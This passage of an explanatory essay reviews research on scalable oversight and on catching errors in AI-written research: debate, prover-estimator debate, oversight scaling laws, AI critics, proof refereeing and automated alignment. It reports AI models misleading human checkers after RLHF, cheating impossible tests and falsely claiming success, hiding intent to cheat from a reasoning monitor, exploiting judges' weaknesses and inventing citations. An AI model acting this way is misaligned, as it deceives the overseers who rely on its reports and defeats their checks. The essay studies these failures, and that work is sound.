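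The size of the gap in problem-solving doesn't explain which pairs benefited, because the smallest gap in the table and the two largest all went with clear gains. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't benefit. In the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The critic's opinion seems to have replaced the judge's own check, much as an earlier examiner's verdict may have done in the Mayfield fingerprint case. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because it is based on only five pairs.

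This experiment also bears on the claim that checking is easier than doing. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems judged 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. But the two ranges aren't directly comparable, because someone who guesses will judge about half of a balanced set of answers correctly and solve almost none of the problems. The models in the pairs that didn't benefit were also better at checking than at solving, so this advantage alone did not make the critic useful.

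Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Developers who want a verdict on one answer could therefore ask for a single independent critique, which takes less computing than a full debate. Using a second consultant to argue for an answer, instead of the critic, brought no significant improvement for one pair of models and made the judge worse for another pair.

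Weak judges may also find an adversarial debate hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step and presented the result to a judge. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The weakest judges probably found an agreed answer easier to follow than two opposing cases. But two models that share a misconception can agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would see no dispute to investigate.

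Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted) than ordinary training on an AI system's ratings. These results matter because debaters can discover a particular judge's blind spots only by training against that judge.

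### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Debate can fail even if the judge is careful and both debaters are equally able. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one such failure in 2020, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but can't tell which.

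Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose N is the product of two unknown primes, each several hundred digits long, and a debater claims N has no factors except 1 and itself. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. A quick test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know at least one of the 1,000 claims is false, but neither can find a range that contains a factor.

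If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, the honest debater has a one in 1,000 chance of challenging the right claim. Even if it guesses correctly, that range is still far too large to search, so the dishonest debater can divide it into another 1,000 ranges and the honest debater has to guess again.

The judge could reject this argument by running the quick test, but many research claims have no such test. The judge also cannot reject every argument that an opponent says has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound argument.

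In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as an answer. It changes what the honest side has to do:

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and argues that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters break that claim down in turn, until they reach one that the judge can settle.

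The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. In the factoring example, it can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and still doubt the argument as a whole. A dishonest prover who doesn't know which range contains the factor can't point to an estimate that is badly wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win such a debate with about as much computation as the opponent, but the proof assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's steps don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. A conclusion that depends on 1,000 independent steps has about a 90% chance of being right if each step has a 99.99% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only about a 37% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. The estimator can therefore defeat a sound argument of this kind by slightly underestimating the probability of each step.

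An ordinary mathematical proof is unstable in this sense, because one false step can ruin it. A case that rests on several independent experiments is more stable, because it can still hold if one of them fails. The method therefore suits some empirical research better than long chains of deduction, where formal proof is most useful. The method also assumes that the judge answers the simplest questions correctly. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, a danger that a more varied panel of judges might reduce.

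### How success changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how supervision depends on the capability gap between AI models. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another. If a supervisor has a rating of S and its opponent a rating of T, the supervisor's expected chance of winning is

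1 / (1 + 10^((T − S)/400)).

A supervisor with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, one rated 200 points lower has a 24% chance, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then had the models play four games against one another and rated each model separately as a supervisor and as an opponent in each game. They used these ratings to estimate how quickly skill at supervising and skill at evading supervision rise with general ability.

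They used these estimates to study a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so if two steps each succeed 70% of the time, for example, both succeed only 49% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first supervisor's, using the best number of steps for each game.

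| Game | What the supervisor tries to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's result of 51.7% is almost no better than chance, because a judge who guesses will choose the right side half the time. The figures for the other games are much lower, but random players would almost never win those games. All four figures are estimates from fitted curves, not counts from contests between models 400 points apart.

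The results of the individual debates are more encouraging. In the main test, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In code, greater ability helped attackers more than it helped supervisors, but stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their malicious programs worked. Among working programs, those written by stronger attackers were no more likely to get past the supervisor.

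These experiments tested models that were told to deceive, and honest mistakes may not follow the same pattern. In 2025 Yefan Zhou and colleagues had AI models check answers written by weaker and stronger models, on 12 sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same checker detected weaker models' errors more easily than stronger models', perhaps because stronger models avoid the mistakes that are easy to see. A model told to hide a flaw plants it on purpose, which may explain why stronger attackers' programs were no harder to catch.

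A 2022 study by William Saunders and others, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. If a human checker can use an AI critic that improves as fast as the model writing the answers, a widening gap in ability between the person and that model may matter less.

### AI critics and their false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes an early attempt to build such a critic. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. Other contractors then reviewed the code and could run it. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

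CriticGPT found substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a human one 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI's researchers could partly control how many by generating 28 versions of each review and choosing among them with a formula that favoured both higher predicted quality and more criticised passages. Giving more weight to the number of passages produced longer reviews, which caught more bugs but contained more false alarms and trivial complaints. A better critic can catch more bugs while raising fewer false alarms, which adjusting this weight can't achieve.

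Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering its objections. These contractors could read and run the code, and reviewers who couldn't would have had much less basis for deciding which comments to keep.

How well a judge sorts a critic's objections affects how many errors are caught. Suppose a paper contains 10 errors and a critic raises 20 objections, 8 right and 12 wrong. A capable judge might keep 7 of the right objections and 2 of the wrong ones. A judge who can't tell them apart and keeps half of each will keep 4 right objections and 6 wrong ones. The share that are right is still 40%, but the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 40%. This judge would do better to forward all 20 objections and ask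 for evidence that settles each one.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists from the relevant fields then judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

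GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated humans. The AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer mentioned.

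The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and were writing to an editor, not a panel of graders. The experiment also can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contained.

Adding more AI reviewers would bring in fewer new ideas than adding people. Kim and colleagues found 21% overlap between pairs of different AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of human reviewers. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from lacking knowledge of a specialty's usual methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating minor issues.

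A reader without specialist knowledge would struggle to recognise at least the first and last of these. In one example, an AI reviewer objected that a program for simulating molecules would fail if a certain matrix became nearly singular, and reported running the code on a singular matrix and getting an error. Anyone who can run the code can confirm the error, but it takes someone who knows the method to judge whether such a matrix would arise in the paper's simulations, and so whether the objection matters. The scientists in this study, who were chosen for their expertise, spent 469 hours on their ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. AI critics save a checker the work of searching for errors, but they can add a great deal of work in judging their criticisms.

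### Choosing between research proposals

Companies that want AI systems to do safety research also need someone to judge which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make that judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety and asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

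At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, others shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. To get a clearer standard, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

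The best-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer on 60% of the 92 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. Baig and colleagues found that every other model they tested scored within the range expected from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest available at other tasks.

Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to the quality of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60%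 at its highest, but did not consistently help the other models.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a judgement is right, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded. If a model had better judgement than the researchers, the test would count some of its best answers as mistakes, as Raju's answer key did in physics. This probably doesn't explain most of the models' low scores, because their judgements were sensitive to the order of the proposals. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had made a serious effort. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web.

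AI models do much better when experiments can show whether their research decisions were good. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems from AI research. A separate AI system wrote the code, so that scores would depend on which experiments participants chose and how they interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human expert on each problem while using less than half as much computing for its experiments. But participants in TasteVal saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas judges in TASTE had to predict from a written plan whether the research would be worth doing.

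## Whether the record of human experts carries over to AI research

Most of what researchers know about missed errors comes from studying human work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute argue that errors in AI-written research will be harder to catch than errors in human work. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of AI safety research. Each generation of agents helps people estimate how likely the next is to be *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own, and the developer releases the next generation if the estimate is low enough. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, but they worry that the estimate could still look convincing and be badly wrong.

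The argument rests on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can say exactly what makes something a bus, but people do it well. Proving a theorem can be very hard but isn't fuzzy, since experts agree on what counts as a proof. Deciding how much a test on a small model reveals about a much larger one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. AI safety research is full of such decisions, because developers can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to judge how far to trust indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty.

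People make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes in AI research may be harder to find:

- Developers train AI systems to win human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to overlook.
- AI systems make some mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers don't think to look for them.
- Agents that share a design and training data also share errors.
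- Agents can produce far more research than people have time to review.
- An AI system's argument may depend on ideas that people can't follow.

To test the comparison directly, researchers would have to give the same referees flawed papers by people and by AI systems, without revealing which were which. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence for each reason is indirect.

### Training for approval

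In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training made people more likely to approve the answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people failed to catch rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs, although the checkers were no less capable.

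Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. On the reading questions they learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming tasks they learned to avoid the mistakes people usually look for, and to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people devised. Wentworth described the same selection of errors in refrigerators, but Wen and colleagues measured it.

The models were small by today's standards, and the checkers were in a hurry. Developers also now rely more on tasks that a program can grade. This avoids human blind spots but lets models exploit gaps in the tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Those failures were easy to recognise because the testers knew the tasks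 were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch, but predict that this will change as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

Human scientists also write to please reviewers, and Hubinger blamed this for much of the replication crisis. But a scientist might receive a few hundred referees' reports in a career, while a developer can score millions of a model's answers, so training can fit a model to its reviewers' blind spots much more closely.

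### What referees found in AI-written proofs

The best evidence on unfamiliar mistakes comes from First Proof, where mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers gave ten problems to publicly available models. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced confident proofs of all ten, of which two were correct. OpenAI used unreleased models with some help from human experts, and thought six of its ten answers were probably right. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later gave OpenAI's total as five correct answers. Google's system appeared to have solved six, but experts disagreed about one.

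Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said the round had shown how hard checking could be, and that no human who knew "what all these words mean" would make some of the errors. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. He thinks students also make errors, but not intentionally.

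Referees in mathematics save time by skipping steps that seem routine. That is reasonable with a human author, because someone who can do the hard part of a proof will usually get the easy part right. It is much riskier with an AI system, which may do the hard part correctly and then get a textbook definition wrong. A referee might easily spot that mistake, but only by checking the step.

For the second round, the organisers commissioned 30 mathematicians to referee 39 answers from four AI systems, each answer no more than 12 pages long (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three specialists judged each answer without knowing which system had written it. If the referees did all the work during their two-day meeting at Harvard, they had roughly four to six hours for each report, somewhat less than the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees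 spent on an average paper.

The organisers rated 5 answers essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions and 3 as needing major revisions, and they rejected 19. At least five of the rejected answers were openly incomplete, and an openly incomplete answer is easier for a checker to deal with than a falsely confident one. Among the rest, some failures would be much easier than others for a less expert checker to notice.

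| Error | Example from the reports | What a checker needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented theorem | An answer quoted a result, equivalent to the problem itself, from a paper that doesn't contain it | The cited paper |
| An exaggerated theorem | An answer claimed that a property held everywhere, when the source said "almost everywhere" | The cited paper, and knowledge that the difference matters |
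| An invented definition | An answer used a wrong definition of the central concept in the problem | The right definition |
| A missing hard step | An answer said that the crucial claim followed from standard arguments | Enough expertise to know that it doesn't |

The exaggerated theorem concerned an equation with random disturbances. The problem depended on exceptional points, where a property that holds almost everywhere can still fail. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate". The invented theorem should have been easier to catch, because it was attributed to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem.

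Referees repeatedly noticed that the answers covered routine material in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the most difficult steps. Specialists who go straight to the difficult steps will catch that kind of error, but a less expert reader might well be reassured by the correct detail.

The answers also often failed to credit earlier work. Several solutions to one geometry problem followed a published paper almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it for the borrowed argument. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the systems also invented references even when explicitly told to check them. A proof with missing credit can still be correct, but its errors are harder to find because a referee who doesn't know an argument's source can't compare it with the original. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that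 referees in the October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

The referees mostly agreed about which answers should pass. They argued longest over an answer about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure. The answer relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature, but it wasn't there. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, but couldn't agree whether the answer needed major revisions or should be rejected. The organisers rejected it.

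These were favourable conditions for checking. People had already solved every problem, the people who posed the problems had suggested the referees, and at least one of them evidently refereed answers to his own problem. In most cases there was probably no capability gap. The detection rate can't be calculated from the reports, because nobody knows whether the 17 answers that passed contain errors that every referee missed. One referee rated an answer essentially flawless but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

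### An error that Kevin Buzzard missed

Experts have also been right about AI-written proofs. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) reports that mathematicians with early access had checked the argument and believed it. About five weeks later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used an AI system to complete a formal proof, which confirmed their judgement.

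Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, missed an error in another text. In a passage of the same post that skybrian, a member of the forum Tildes, has reproduced, he describes asking Claude Fable and ChatGPT to write an account of a theory he needed for his formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard was an expert and a wary reader, having distrusted other mathematicians on technical details for nine years, but he noticed nothing wrong when he read the account. A company called Logos then ran it through an AI tool, which found a false claim and produced a counterexample. The text had misdescribed a standard construction, and a busy referee would skip that sort of passage.

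Buzzard thought the counterexample was much more useful than a complaint that the argument was hard to follow, because he could confirm the error and correct the text. When another mathematician sent him 12 pages of AI-written argument later that week, he refused to read them and asked for a formal proof. The proof arrived four hours later, and Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that it stated the right result and that Lean accepted it. The result answered a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry.

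### Shared errors and too much to read

Shared errors affect how people combine results as well as how they check them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't scheming, all of which assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe before the studies, and each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the studies are independent and all ten are favourable, the system is 99.9% likely to be safe.

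Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in that case every study will be favourable whether or not the system is safe. The ten favourable results are then nearly twice as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 1.96.

This makes the system only 66% likely to be safe. A single favourable study would have made it 64% likely, so the other nine add just two percentage points. A reviewer could find no mistake in any of the ten papers and still be far too confident that the system is safe. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008, when they priced mortgage securities using data from years in which American house prices had mostly risen.

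Human researchers can reach the same wrong conclusion, as physicists did about the aether. But human research groups differ in training and temperament, while a developer may assign thousands of copies of one model to a problem. Kohli's measurements of AI judges suggest that using models from several companies would help less than one might hope.

The volume of AI research makes these problems worse. Xena reports that three of the 722 papers OpenAI released have been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. First Proof needed up to 60 days of referees' time to review 39 short answers. At the 60-day rate, 722 papers would take more than 1,100 days of specialists' time, even if none were longer than 12 pages. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. Researchers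 would score the new studies by how well a second agent could use them to predict the original conclusions.

Reviewers who know that some AI research is unreliable can trust all of it less. If they do, the main result of undetected errors may be wasted effort, because a million papers that nobody trusts teach us little more than a few thousand good ones. But people need to know roughly how unreliable the work is to judge how much to trust it, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to trust it too much.

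### Arguments that people cannot follow

The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had an enormous argument to check and little time. Lausson reported in early November 2026 that OpenAI would release the Lean version first and the written proof later. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking, among other things, whether the Lean proof matched the written argument. By 25 November they had finished reviewing OpenAI's first submission. They had found the weakness in the formal theorem, and also that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it built on.

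The committee could not keep up with everything people sent it, even though it didn't have to check the steps of a proof. OpenAI had sent it further material, and other people had submitted work on the same theory. After controversy over the decision to hold OpenAI's material back, Douglas and colleagues released all the rest of it, marked as unassessed, and said they couldn't promise to review every submission from others.

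Mathematicians can fall back on formal proof when they can't follow an argument. AI safety has no equivalent yet, because nobody knows how to express "this system is safe" precisely enough for a computer to check a proof of it. If an AI system's case for the safety of its successor used concepts that no person understood, reviewers could judge it by little except the system's past record. Mild signs of this difficulty appear even in First Proof, where one referee described a correct answer as following the human solution "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

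### Ways in which AI is easier to check than people

Checkers can do some things with an AI author that they can't do with a human one, such as running it again. Nobody could repeat Schön's experiments, but First Proof ran every system itself and published the prompts, answers and logs. A full run of the ten problems in the second batch cost between $117 and about $4,800 per system. Checkers can also measure how often an AI system errs on problems with known answers, or put the same question to ten fresh copies without giving any copy the others' answers. If the copies disagree, at least one is wrong, though copies that agree may all share a mistake.

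An AI system will also answer questions for as long as a checker wants to ask them, whereas few human authors would be as patient with an ordinary reader as Andrew Wiles was with Nick Katz. But Katz could tell a good answer from a bad one, which weaker AI models often couldn't do when they questioned stronger ones in Zhang and colleagues' simulations.

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a checker something like an author's private notebooks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, compared with about 60% when it could see only that model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model being monitored for revealing in its reasoning that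 it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Written reasoning is therefore useful to a checker only if the model hasn't been trained to make that reasoning look good.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems:

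1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the process repeats.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Kirchner and colleagues also found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. The model trained to be checkable gained about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be right, so a developer would have to give up some performance.

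No editor could train a human author in this way. However, the method requires someone to know which solutions are correct, at least during training. That is possible for school mathematics but not for the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. They would need evidence that a habit of writing checkable solutions carries over from mathematics to those judgements.

AI systems have also found errors that experts made. GPT-6 Astra corrected several of the physicists' own solutions in Raju's test. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers that had passed peer review. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. Most were minor, and the 83% figure doesn't measure how many errors the checker missed.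 But the papers' authors and, presumably, the referees had missed all 263. This is good evidence that AI can make up for human inattention, but weaker evidence that it can make up for human misjudgement, since experts could confirm these errors once the checker had pointed them out.

### What carries over from the human record

The findings about checkers carry over better than the findings about authors, because the checkers are often the same people.

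| Finding about human work | Does it apply to AI research? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss many errors even when they are as capable as the author | Yes. They bring the same habits and the same shortage of time. |
| Certificates and formal proofs let a weaker checker catch errors | Yes. The method doesn't depend on who the author is. |
| People defer to an author who is usually right | Yes. They accepted wrong answers from AI models that they knew to be fallible. |
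| An author who handles the hard steps well can be trusted with the easy ones | No. AI systems' strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently. |
| A good record justifies some trust in new work | Partly. Checkers can test an AI system far more often than a person, but a new version may behave differently. |
| Independent groups that reach the same result support one another | Much less, if the groups are copies of one model or share a theory. |
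| Later research exposes errors that reviewers missed | Only where people can afford to wait. |

Having time to discover errors may matter most. Kempe's error lasted 11 years and the wrong chromosome count about 30, but mathematics and biology recovered. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has progressed despite poor individual judgement because researchers build on one another's results and find out which ones fail. This process works well in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, and less well in psychology. They think AI safety may not be able to rely on it at all, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may learn of the mistake only after releasing it.

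One objection is that developers already learn from released AI models, much as engineers learn from minor accidents. They have found and corrected many faults in models too weak to do lasting damage. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test their methods on such models, where misbehaviour is often easy to notice, but doubt that the methods will keep working on systems more capable than people. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether dangerous faults will first appear in a mild form. The history of refereeing and auditing can't settle this, because people know only about the errors they survived long enough to discover.
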